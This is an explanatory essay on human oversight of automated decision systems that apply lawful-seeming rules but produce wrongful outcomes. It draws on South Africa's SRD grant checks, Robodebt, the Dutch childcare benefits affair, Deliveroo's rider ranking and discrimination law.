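# Human oversight of AI systems that work as designed but produce unlawful or unethical outcomes

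## Systems that work as designed and still produce wrong outcomes

Human oversight of AI and other automated systems means that people monitor a system, judge its outputs and can intervene. Legislators, regulators and companies widely rely on it as a safeguard when a system helps decide who gets a benefit, a job interview or the next shift. Some harmful decisions result from a malfunction, in which the system departs from its specification, for example because of a coding fault or corrupted data. Others are designed-in outcomes, which a system produces when it works as its designers specified. These outcomes can be as unlawful or unethical as those of a malfunction, and they are harder to catch because testing the system against its specification will show no fault.

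Even simple programs can produce such outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, applies the term "automated decision-making" to both AI systems and programs that follow predefined rules in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Two of the best-documented cases, a South African grant and an Australian debt recovery scheme, involved systems that applied simple rules.

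### The South African grant

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 to support unemployed adults through the Covid-19 pandemic, and has repeatedly extended it. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults whose monthly income is below R624. About 8 million people receive it, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and several government databases every month.

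In the Daily Maverick, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies in Johannesburg, gave an invented example of how this can go wrong. A woman with no job or steady income collects money for her aunt's funeral on behalf of the family. Friends and relatives pay into her bank account, and the money goes on the burial. When she applies for the grant, the bank check picks up the deposits and her application is rejected. Nobody asks her what the money was for. This is an advocate's illustration, since the centre represented an organisation that joined the litigation over the grant as a friend of the court. But the High Court later described the same mechanism, in which the check counts all money that enters an account, whatever its purpose, and a total above R624 in a month leads to a refusal.

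The checks had a legal basis in regulations that the Minister of Social Development issued under the Social Assistance Act in April 2022 and later amended. Under Regulation 1, a person has "insufficient means" if they receive no income or financial support. Regulation 2(3) allows SASSA to establish this with a declaration from the applicant, a screening questionnaire and a "proxy means test", an indirect estimate of the person's resources. The test consists of bank verification and checks against databases that may indicate income. The regulations did not define "income" or "financial support", and SASSA took the words to cover practically any deposit. Regulation 6(c) barred applicants from submitting evidence on appeal that they had not supplied with the original application, so the woman in the example could not have sent in the undertaker's invoice.

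When the 2022 regulations took effect, applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. About 69% of applications succeeded in each month, so the drop in approvals mostly reflects people who did not apply. The same regulations also cut the income threshold and closed every route except the online one. The drop therefore does not measure how many people the bank check wrongly refused, although critics often cite it as an effect of automation.

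Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in court. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). He held that "income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" means other regular money that the person has a legal right to receive, so contributions to a funeral are neither income nor financial support. He declared several rules unconstitutional and invalid, including the provisions for bank and database checks and the bar on new evidence. He found that the fully automated bank check was unfair and unreasonable, and that it breached the constitutional rights to equality and access to social security. He noted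 that SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

Twala accepted that a large public scheme needs safeguards against fraud and waste. He also found that the government had kept these checks to reduce the number of beneficiaries and save money. That motive matters legally, but the same check would refuse the same woman even if an official had adopted it in good faith.

allAfrica reported that Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, citing the complexity and seriousness of the case. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, counsel for SASSA argued that the system has about 15 million people in it and that human intervention on that scale would lead to "administrative paralysis". Counsel for the Treasury said that no system is perfect and that some compromises are unavoidable.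 SASSA's counsel acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that those people could appeal and have their information corrected. This is a reasonable answer for someone with an outdated record, but it does less for the woman with the funeral money, whose bank record is accurate and who needs a chance to explain it. The state had conceded in the High Court that the appeal procedure was too narrow.

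The appeal judges reserved judgment, and Damons reported on 25 November 2026 that the government was still waiting for it. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) explains that the government appealed the High Court's orders instead of carrying them out, so they have not changed how the grant works. If the ruling stands, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces*.

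### Malfunction, unlawful design and permitted design

The South African litigation involved several kinds of failure, which call for different remedies. The two organisations alleged, among other things, that the bank check sometimes registered income when the applicant had received no money. That would be a malfunction, which someone could find by comparing the program's output with its specification, and which a programmer could fix without changing any rule.

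With an unlawful design, by contrast, the program follows its specification, but the specification conflicts from the start with the law that governs the decision. Better code will not fix this and may do more harm by applying the unlawful rule more consistently. The organisation has to change the design or abandon it.

Some designs are legally permitted but still produce outcomes that conflict with a legal or ethical norm in some cases. Estimating income from bank deposits works for many people, but it misjudges a person who holds money for someone else, shares an account with relatives or has just taken out a loan. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar who discussed the grant in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), stresses that automated systems are not inherently unlawful, but that their use needs monitoring against constitutional requirements.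 The remedy in such cases may be to keep the general rule but make an exception or review the individual case.

It is not always clear whether a system has malfunctioned or worked as designed. SASSA's database checks, for instance, can match an applicant to an outdated entry in the unemployment insurance records. The parties to the case accepted that the databases were unreliable, yet SASSA kept refusing people who appeared in them without finding out why they did. When an organisation knows that a source is often wrong and still specifies that a match leads to refusal, the wrongful refusals are part of the design, even though wrong data look like a malfunction. The two organisations cited a 2021 estimate by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit that such errors falsely excluded about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the 2022 regulations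 and was one side's evidence in court, so it is at best a rough guide to the present system.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer case of an unlawful design. The Department of Human Services started it in 2015 to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official investigation into the conduct of six people involved, describes the method. The department took a recipient's annual employment income from tax records and averaged it over the fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the recipient to show that they had not under-reported. It demanded repayment from those who failed to do so.

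In a made-up example, a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, A$6,500 in all, although each step of the arithmetic is correct. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, observed in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

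That assumption was the legal defect. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme did not calculate income by the method that the Social Security Act 1991 mandated or implied. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in the relevant fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. The inquiry found that the results were often inaccurate and that the scheme was flawed from the outset. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's government statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

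The scheme was unlawful from the start, but this was not obvious. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal obstacle. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone and cancelled the existing ones. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court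 approves a $112 million settlement* records that in June 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, and the government consented to declarations that some of its decisions had not been valid.

### What "lawful in design" can mean

Calling a system "lawful" can mean that a statute or regulation authorises it. The South African bank checks had such authority on paper, while Robodebt's averaging did not. "Lawful" can also mean that the system complies with product rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, which govern how an organisation builds, tests and documents certain systems. Such compliance does little to establish whether a given claimant has a right to a benefit, which depends on social security law. A well-documented and thoroughly tested averaging program would still have miscalculated the student's income.

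Sometimes a system is considered lawful only because nobody has yet challenged it successfully. In 2017 Robodebt's defenders could cite a favourable finding from the Ombudsman. In South Africa, an earlier lawsuit over the 2022 regulations ended in a settlement that raised the income threshold, and the bank checks continued without a ruling on their validity until 2025.

Legal rules also form a hierarchy. A program has to follow the regulation it implements, the regulation has to stay within the statute, and both have to respect the constitution. Other statutes, such as those on data protection or equality, also apply. A design can therefore satisfy one level and breach a higher one. On Twala's ruling, bank verification is an example, because Regulation 2(3) expressly permits it but the constitution does not.

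If "income" only ever meant regular earnings, as he read it, then SASSA had also been misapplying its own regulation whenever it counted a one-off gift. The state disputes this, arguing that leaving out substantial loans and gifts would produce senseless results and could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. The parties therefore disagree about both whether the regulation was valid and whether the program followed it, and the appeal court could side with the government on one question and against it on the other. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa also invoke the Protection of Personal Information Act, which limits decisions made by purely automated means.

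A system's legal status can therefore change while its code stays the same. If the appeal court upholds the ruling, the bank check was an unlawful design that a minister had authorised. If the court reverses the ruling on every point, the design was permitted, and the refusal of the woman with the funeral money may have been lawful.

The outcome would arguably still be wrong, because the grant is meant to help people who cannot support themselves, and she cannot. The state's best reply is that resources are limited and that a scheme for millions of people needs rules that a computer can apply quickly, even if it makes some mistakes. This is a serious argument for a simple first check, but a much weaker one for refusing to look at her explanation afterwards.

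The Department of Social Services originally thought that Robodebt needed a change in the legislation. If Parliament had made that change, the demand to the student might have been lawful. She would still have faced a debt for income that she did not have in the weeks in question, and the ethical objection would be nearly as strong.

### Who builds, who uses and who decides

Several parties are involved when a system works as designed and still produces a wrong outcome. The provider is the organisation that builds the system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the authority or company that uses it on people. The affected person is the claimant, applicant or worker about whom the system makes or informs a decision. A reviewer is someone the deployer assigns to check the system's outputs. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as the Department of Human Services was when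 it developed and ran Robodebt. In South Africa, SASSA is the deployer. The bank check was fully automated, so people were refused on the basis of a month's deposits without a reviewer first checking the result. Under both schemes, the task of spotting a wrong result fell largely to the affected person.

A fully automated system's output takes effect as the decision, while a decision-support system gives a score or recommendation to a person who decides. The distinction can become less clear in practice. The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated.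 It therefore recommends that deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume they are running an automated system and organise human oversight accordingly.

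## General rules and the exceptional case

A benefits agency that handles millions of claims has to decide most of them by rules it adopted before knowing anything about the claimants. Even a carefully drafted and correctly applied rule will sometimes produce a result that its drafters would not have wanted. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about what the person applying the rule should do then. Automation adds to the problem because a program applies the rule to exceptional cases in the same way as to ordinary ones.

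Under a hypothetical rule, a claimant who misses a scheduled appointment at the job centre loses four weeks of unemployment benefit. The rule exists to keep claimants looking for work.

### Why rules misfire

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that all law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. Lawmakers therefore settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. He blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker, because human affairs are too varied for one wording to fit them all. When a case did not fit the general wording, he thought it right to correct the omission and "to say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He called this correction equity and considered it a kind of justice, better than strict legal justice. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos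 used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

Suppose an ambulance takes a claimant to hospital on the morning of her appointment. The legislature would surely have excused her if it had thought of the case, so equity requires the agency to keep paying. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows what the legislature would have wanted, or when it considered an exception and rejected it.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a rule covers a case at all. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes (quoted in the blog post *Almost as Good as ‘No Vehicles in the Park’*). The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart wanted to separate a rule's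 core of clear applications from a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Judges can apply the core without asking what the law ought to be, but in the penumbra they have to make a choice. Hart used the term "open texture" for the fact that even a carefully drafted rule will meet cases to which its words neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. In the job centre example, a claimant who stayed in bed did not "attend". It is less clear whether a claimant attended if they arrived fifteen minutes late, or telephoned at the appointed time because the trains had stopped.

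The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart that words alone cannot settle even the apparently clear cases. He imagined a station with a rule against sleeping, which the management adopted to stop homeless people from living there. A businessman nods off while waiting for a delayed train. Schauer considers this a better example than Fuller's more famous one, in which patriots want to mount a military truck in the park as a memorial, because one can doubt whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. The businessman is undoubtedly asleep, so the wording of the rule clearly covers him, but applying it seems pointless.

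*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), an earlier article, gives a more general account of such cases. It describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose but fits it imperfectly. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, as when "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant. It is under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover, as when the same rule lets a customer bring in a bear. The appointment rule is over-inclusive for a claimant who misses her appointment because she is at a job interview, and under-inclusive for one who attends every appointment but never applies for a job.

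DeCew notes in a review of Schauer's book that he does not regard this misfit as a defect. If officials could set the appointment rule aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, it would only be a rule of thumb. It works as a rule to the extent that they follow it even where it fits badly. But Schauer argues that rules in American law typically have only presumptive force. An official considers the wider circumstances briefly, if at all, and departs from the rule only if something there weighs strongly against it, so slightly wrong results are allowed to stand but grossly wrong ones are not.

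A program that applies the appointment rule without exception reads a database field that records whether the claimant attended, and stops the payment if the answer is no. The woman in hospital loses her benefit because the program receives no information about hospital admissions. Officials treated the rule as a strong presumption, but the program makes it absolute, although nobody has changed its wording.

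Someone also has to settle Hart's doubtful cases in advance. A programmer may decide that arriving more than ten minutes late counts as not attending, or a receptionist may have a form with no box for telephone calls. Either may be interpreting the law without realising it. Similarly, the South African grant system treated any bank deposit as a sign of income. Automation can also remove exceptions that an agency never knew its clerks were making, such as phoning absent claimants before recording a missed appointment.

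Software can also reduce the misfit between general rules and individual cases. It can apply hundreds of exceptions that no clerk could remember, and narrow categories tend to fit better than broad ones. An agency with lawful access to hospital admission records could exempt patients automatically, but it could not do the same for people whose circumstances it had failed to anticipate.

### The argument for human judgement

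The computer scientist Reuben Binns, who writes on fairness in automated decisions, has explained why a person might still be needed even if a system is accurate and free of bias. He starts from individual justice, the principle that decision-makers should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances and not by generalising from others. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

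1. Some decisions call for individual justice.
2. An algorithm works from a limited set of features, and people with the same values for those features get the same output.
3. It therefore judges each person by a generalisation about everyone who shares those values. Adding features makes the group smaller, but it remains a group.
4. A human reviewer can look at information outside those features, and can consider reasons that the designers did not provide for, such as mitigating circumstances.
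5. Human judgement may therefore serve individual justice where the algorithm cannot.

The starting premise is moral, and its force depends on what is being decided. Few people would demand individual assessment for a library fine, but more would if they stood to lose a month's income. The description of algorithms is accurate for rule-based benefit programs and most scoring models. It fits current language models less well, because they can read a claimant's letter and ask her questions. An agency that used one could consider facts that nobody had listed in advance, but it would still have to decide whether to let the model make exceptions.

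One objection to the claim about human reviewers is that people generalise too. An official who believes a claimant's explanation may do so because similar explanations have turned out to be true. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the official can notice something new about the case. But a reviewer with two minutes per case and the same data as the program will rarely do so.

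Geddes (2022) goes further than Binns, arguing in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that using predictive algorithms in court decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. That is hard to accept without qualification, since courts also apply fixed time limits and age thresholds, which generalise just as much. The related idea of a right to a human decision is also unsettled. Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law has embraced it but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

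The American political scientist Michael Lipsky made a more practical case for discretion in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which described the work of frontline public servants. As Davy summarises it in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, teachers, nurses and social workers need discretion because rules are always incomplete, resources are limited and every client is different. Davy applies this to the Integrated Assessment Tool, a rule-based program that Australia has used since November 2025 to determine how much home care funding an older person receives. An assessor interviews the person at home and enters the answers, and the program assigns one of eight funding levels. The assessor can override the result only in a few predefined circumstances, and some assessors have said they feel "handcuffed".

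By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their assessments, and the media reported that some had received less funding than before although their needs had grown. The number of requests does not show how many assessments were wrong. The responsible minister, Sam Rae, replied that the previous system had allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. Davy concedes that Rae may be right, but argues that people must still be able to understand and contest the results.

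### The argument for keeping to the rule

Rae's reply reflects a broader argument against discretion. Officials who decide without fixed rules also make mistakes, which are harder to detect because there is no clear standard to compare their decisions with.

Schauer defends rules on the grounds that real officials are not ideal. He suggests that legal theorists who want judges to be free to do justice tend to imagine themselves as the judge. But a legal system has to work with the officials it has, including inspectors, police officers and clerks. Rules determine how much power each of them holds. A police officer told to fine everyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides only how fast a car was going, while one told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as safe and which drivers to excuse. Schauer adds that officials who may reconsider the limits of their role in each case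 will usually end up giving themselves more power. A rule that is sometimes wrong can therefore be better than leaving the decision to officials who are wrong more often.

Even conscientious officials can misjudge the case in front of them. Sherwin, discussing Schauer's later work on judges, writes that people resolving a concrete dispute tend to focus on the facts that come most readily to mind and neglect background probabilities. A reviewer who hears a moving story may forget how often such stories prove false, and may turn down another claimant whose reason is equally good but badly explained.

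Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Fuller thought the station's rule obviously should not apply to the dozing businessman. But an attendant who could excuse him would have to judge from appearances who is a traveller and who is homeless, and would probably let respectable-looking people sleep. A strict rule at least requires the attendant to wake everyone.

Officials have also harmed people by departing from the rules. In *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest court for benefits of this kind, reviewed its own rulings. One case involved parents who used a particular childminding agency. The Dutch Tax Administration investigated them and abruptly stopped their childcare benefit. The National Ombudsman later reported on 232 such families. In March 2017 the court held that the officials had acted without due care and had broken the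 rules on suspending payments.

Equal treatment is a further argument for strict rules. Two claimants with the same facts get the same result, whichever office they visit, and an outsider can check this by comparing their files. The difficulty is deciding which facts have to be the same. The appointment rule considers only attendance, so it treats the claimant at a job interview the same as the claimant who stayed in bed. Applying the rule consistently prevents favouritism, but attendance may still be the wrong thing to measure.

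Claimants can also predict how a clear rule will affect them and plan accordingly. Schauer considers arguments from certainty and predictability overstated, and relies on them less than on the argument about power. These arguments are also weak if the agency keeps the rule secret. The Australian government had not released the technical specifications of its assessment tool, so older people could not have predicted their classification, even if the program assigned it consistently.

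The case for strict rules is strongest when officials are unreliable, and it weakens as the loss to the individual grows. Schauer's own account of presumptive rules leaves room for exceptions when a result is grossly wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the losses were very large, and for years the rule allowed almost no exceptions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands helps working parents pay for nurseries and childminders. In 2019, 656,000 parents received more than €3 billion. They get the money in advance, add a contribution based on their income, and must be able to show afterwards that they paid the full cost of the care. The Childcare Act, which took effect in 2005, did not specify what should happen if a parent could prove payment of only part of the cost. The benefits department of the Tax Administration took the view that such a parent had no entitlement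 for that year and had to repay the whole benefit, which became known as the all-or-nothing approach.

The approach came from officials' and judges' interpretation of the law, not from an algorithm. The department began checking past payments more systematically after 2009. In 2011 and 2012, the first disputes reached the Council of State (Raad van State), which later reviewed its own conduct. The parents in these disputes could document almost no payments or none at all. In one case, they could account for €1,600 out of €60,000. The court accepted the department's interpretation, partly because it wanted to deter fraud and ensure that public money was properly spent.

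The judges also took into account that the legislature had deliberately left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules where they had unreasonable effects. The Council of State's advisory division had warned that a mass scheme needed such a clause, but the government did not follow the advice and parliament voted down amendments to add one. It was therefore hard to justify an exception by Aristotle's test, since the judges could say that the legislature had considered exceptions and refused them. But the Act left open whether a parent with a small gap in her records should repay everything, so the judges could have interpreted the Act more mildly without making an exception to it.

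In later cases, the amounts parents could not account for were smaller, but the consequences remained the same. In one much-cited case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros. The department argued that parents who had to repay only the missing part would have no financial reason to pay their own contribution. That may justify a penalty, but hardly one unrelated to the size of the shortfall.

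Parents had three levels of human review. They could object to the department, appeal to a district court and then appeal to the Council of State. More than sixty Council of State judges took part in childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020. They discussed the approach at length in 2014 and 2016 but kept it, because they believed that their earlier interpretation of the law left no room for a proportionate result. Some members and staff later said that colleagues had strongly emphasised uniformity and that it was hard to raise their unease about individual outcomes. The district court in Rotterdam had already begun to apply a proportionate approach and wrote to the Council of State about it. Council of State judges discussed the letter in February 2014, but the court never received an answer. As late as July 2018, in a ruling that Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2019) annotated, the Council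 of State found that recovering childcare benefit from a parent did not interfere with her right to family life.

The judges also knew little about what happened after their rulings. Civil courts handled the collection of the debts, and the department's representatives assured the Council of State that parents could get an affordable payment plan. But the department ignored some of the parents' other debts when it calculated what they could pay, so some parents with a payment plan still faced forced collection.

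From 2015 the judges steered about a hundred cases towards settlements, often with a more favourable decision or a payment plan. This was about a tenth of the cases in which the department had cut the benefit to nothing. Nobody registered the settlements or told the district courts about them. The settlements helped those families, but the Raad van State review concludes that they probably kept the court from changing the rule. Other parents in similar situations still had to repay everything.

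The court changed course in two rulings on 23 October 2019. It held that the department had to apply the principle of proportionality both when it determined how much benefit a parent was entitled to and when it recovered money. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) comment that the ruling on recovery departs from earlier case law and requires the department to weigh the interests involved. Parliament had not changed the provisions. The judges read the same text differently, which shows that the statute had not required the all-or-nothing approach as clearly as they had thought. Most legal scholars who have since commented consider the old interpretation wrong, although a minority defend it. In its 2021 review, the court said that it could and should have acted earlier, and apologised to the parents.

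The Minister of Finance set out the new method in a decree of 20 December 2019, published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Toeslagen. Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019). In an example from the decree, a nursery charges €10,000 for a year, and the parent receives 90% of this, €9,000, in advance. She pays the nursery only €9,500. The department now calculates her entitlement as 90% of the €9,500 she paid, which is €8,550, so she has to repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have had to repay the full €9,000.

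Parliament later added the exceptions it had once rejected. The amended law requires officials to weigh the interests involved and avoid disproportionate results. It also contains a general hardship clause, a separate hardship scheme for childcare benefit and a safety-net provision.

The department also used risk profiles and investigation methods that drew on records of nationality, including dual nationality, and kept a blacklist. These practices were separate from the recovery rule, though accounts of the affair often merge the two. The Raad van State review calls the practices improper and notes that they did not come to light in the appeals, where parents had not complained about them.

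Risk selection influenced whose payments the department investigated, and the recovery rule determined how much parents had to repay for a gap in their records. Each could cause harm without the other. Parents with a small gap would still have lost the whole benefit if the department had chosen whom to investigate at random. If it had always recovered money proportionately, some parents would still have come under suspicion because of their nationality. Together the two practices are worse, because a harsh rule will more often harm a group that officials check more often.

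### Which exceptions to write into the rules

Much of the harm from the all-or-nothing approach could have been avoided without giving anyone discretion. The formula in the 2019 decree is a general rule, and a computer can apply it as easily as the old one. The same is true of several corrections the Council of State made before 2019. It limited recovery to five years and barred the department from reclaiming the benefit over rounding differences. The department also lost its right to recover money if a parent had sent in the requested documents and the department had left them untouched for at least three years. In each case designers can foresee the situation, describe it precisely and check it against data the agency already holds. Such exceptions belong in the rules, so that everyone who qualifies benefits without having to ask.

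Other exceptions depend on facts that no database contains. Some Dutch parents had given the login for their government account to people or organisations who then claimed benefit in their name. Some of these parents may have been deceived and others may have taken part in the fraud, but their files look the same. To tell them apart, someone has to ask each parent what they knew at the time and decide whether to believe the answer. Judgement is also necessary when considerations conflict, such as a family's hardship and the need to deter false claims. And no list of exceptions can include circumstances that nobody has foreseen, which were Aristotle's main concern.

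An agency can still write rules about how people make such judgements. Schauer distinguishes rules that determine an outcome from rules that give someone the power to decide, and a hardship clause is the second kind. Designers can also specify when the program must stop and refer a case to a reviewer, even if they don't know what the reviewer will find. For example, the program could stop when the repayment is many times larger than the shortfall or when the claimant has sent an explanation. These triggers detect only the signs that designers thought of, so affected people also need a way to request a review.

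Reviewers should record each exception and their reasons for it, which the Dutch judges failed to do with their settlements. Supervisors can then compare decisions and look for favouritism, which partly addresses Schauer's concern about the power of officials. If reviewers keep granting the same exception, the agency can add it to the rules, so that it also applies to people who never asked for a review.

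## Neutral criteria that disadvantage a group

A hardship clause helps claimants with unusual cases, but it helps less when a rule disadvantages a whole group, because the members' cases are not unusual and each refusal may look correct on its own. Suppose the job centre in the earlier example schedules every appointment for 7.30 a.m., before schools open. Single parents, most of whom are women, will miss more appointments than other claimants. Women will therefore lose their benefit more often than men, even though the rule does not mention sex and the program applies it to everyone in the same way.

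European lawyers call this indirect discrimination. US law has the related notion of disparate impact.

### Indirect discrimination in EU law

EU directives forbid indirect discrimination on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. They apply most broadly to employment, and the rules on sex discrimination also cover unemployment benefit.

A court first looks for a provision, criterion or practice that is neutral on its face, such as the 7.30 appointment. If the rule openly treated women worse, it would be direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify. The court then asks whether the criterion puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. Claimants often use statistics to show this. But the main directives also cover a criterion that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, so a court can act on a rule's foreseeable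 effect before there is data on how many people it harmed.

Once a claimant has made this plausible, the organisation has to justify the criterion with a legitimate aim, such as checking that claimants are looking for work. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, does not accept saving money alone as a sufficient aim. The criterion must also be appropriate, which means it advances the aim, and necessary, which means nothing less harmful would achieve it. The job centre would probably fail on necessity, because appointments at ten o'clock would serve just as well.

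A neutral criterion can be unlawful without proof that the organisation meant to disadvantage anyone. In the 1986 *Bilka* case, a German department store excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme, and most part-timers were women. The Court of Justice held that the store had to show a real business need for the exclusion, whatever its motives.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

The Tribunal of Bologna applied this kind of test to an automated system in an order of 31 December 2020. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked shifts on Mondays for the coming week. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., and the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts were left. One statistic, "reliability", fell when a rider missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead. The other, "participation", measured how often the rider worked at the busiest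 times, on weekend evenings. Simple counts were enough to produce the result, without machine learning.

Three trade unions sued, arguing that a rider who joined a strike lost reliability points and therefore the chance of good shifts. The court agreed that the ranking was discriminatory, because it treated someone who stayed away for a trivial reason the same as someone who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. The court considered striking an expression of personal belief, which the Italian rules implementing the EU employment directive protect.

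Deliveroo could legitimately want riders to turn up for their shifts. But it already disregarded absences caused by certain injuries or platform faults. Since it could take these reasons into account, it was hard to argue that ignoring all others was necessary. The company also had the burden of justification, so its failure to prove in court how the calculation worked in detail counted against it. The court ordered it to pay the unions €50,000, although Deliveroo had already abandoned the booking system that November.

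The effect followed from the definition of reliability, so the unions did not have to compare the scores of strikers and other riders. Anyone who read the definition with strikes or illness in mind could have predicted the effect. With most screening tools, it is less obvious and shows up only in the figures.

### Disparate impact in US law

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

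National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* illustrates the three steps of a disparate impact claim with employers that reject applicants who have a criminal record. The applicant must first identify the practice and show that it causes a disparate impact, for instance on Black applicants. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A company hiring school bus drivers could probably justify excluding people with recent convictions for drink-driving. Even if the employer justifies the practice, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

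The EU and US tests are similar, but under the EU test the organisation has to show that it could not achieve its aim by less harmful means, whereas in the US the applicant has to find a less harmful alternative. Finding one is difficult for someone who does not know how a screening tool works. US law also gives employers an easier defence in age cases, where they can rely on a "reasonable factor other than age".

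### Correlated criteria and substitute targets

A neutral criterion can disadvantage a group simply by correlating with membership of that group. People who have been seriously ill are more likely to have gaps in their employment history, so a tool that marks down gaps will tend to mark them down. Deleting disability from the data does not help, because the gaps still carry some of the same information. The remedy may be to drop the criterion or to ask applicants why they have a gap.

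A subtler problem can arise from the choice of target variable, which is what a machine-learning model learns to predict. Employers want to find good employees, but no database records who is good, so they have to choose a measurable substitute. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers a company that chooses "rarely late". If poorer employees live further from the city centre, traffic jams and late trains will delay them more often. If people with an immigrant background are also poorer on average, the model will learn to rank them lower, even if they do better work than their punctual colleagues.

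Past human decisions can also be a poor target for a program to predict. In the 1980s a British medical school wanted to find promising students and built a program to help sort its applications. It used the files of earlier applicants and the staff's decisions on them, so the program predicted whom the staff would have admitted. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had apparently done so.

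Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known example in a 2019 article in *Science*. US hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. The program did not consider race. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a result, at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the disparity. The researchers largely removed the disparity by having the program predict a combination of health and cost instead.

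Organisations can easily overlook a bad target, because improving the model's accuracy only makes it better at predicting the wrong thing. A better target may also be harder to measure. For example, a supervisor's careful assessment takes more work than a time clock record, and it can reflect the supervisor's prejudices.

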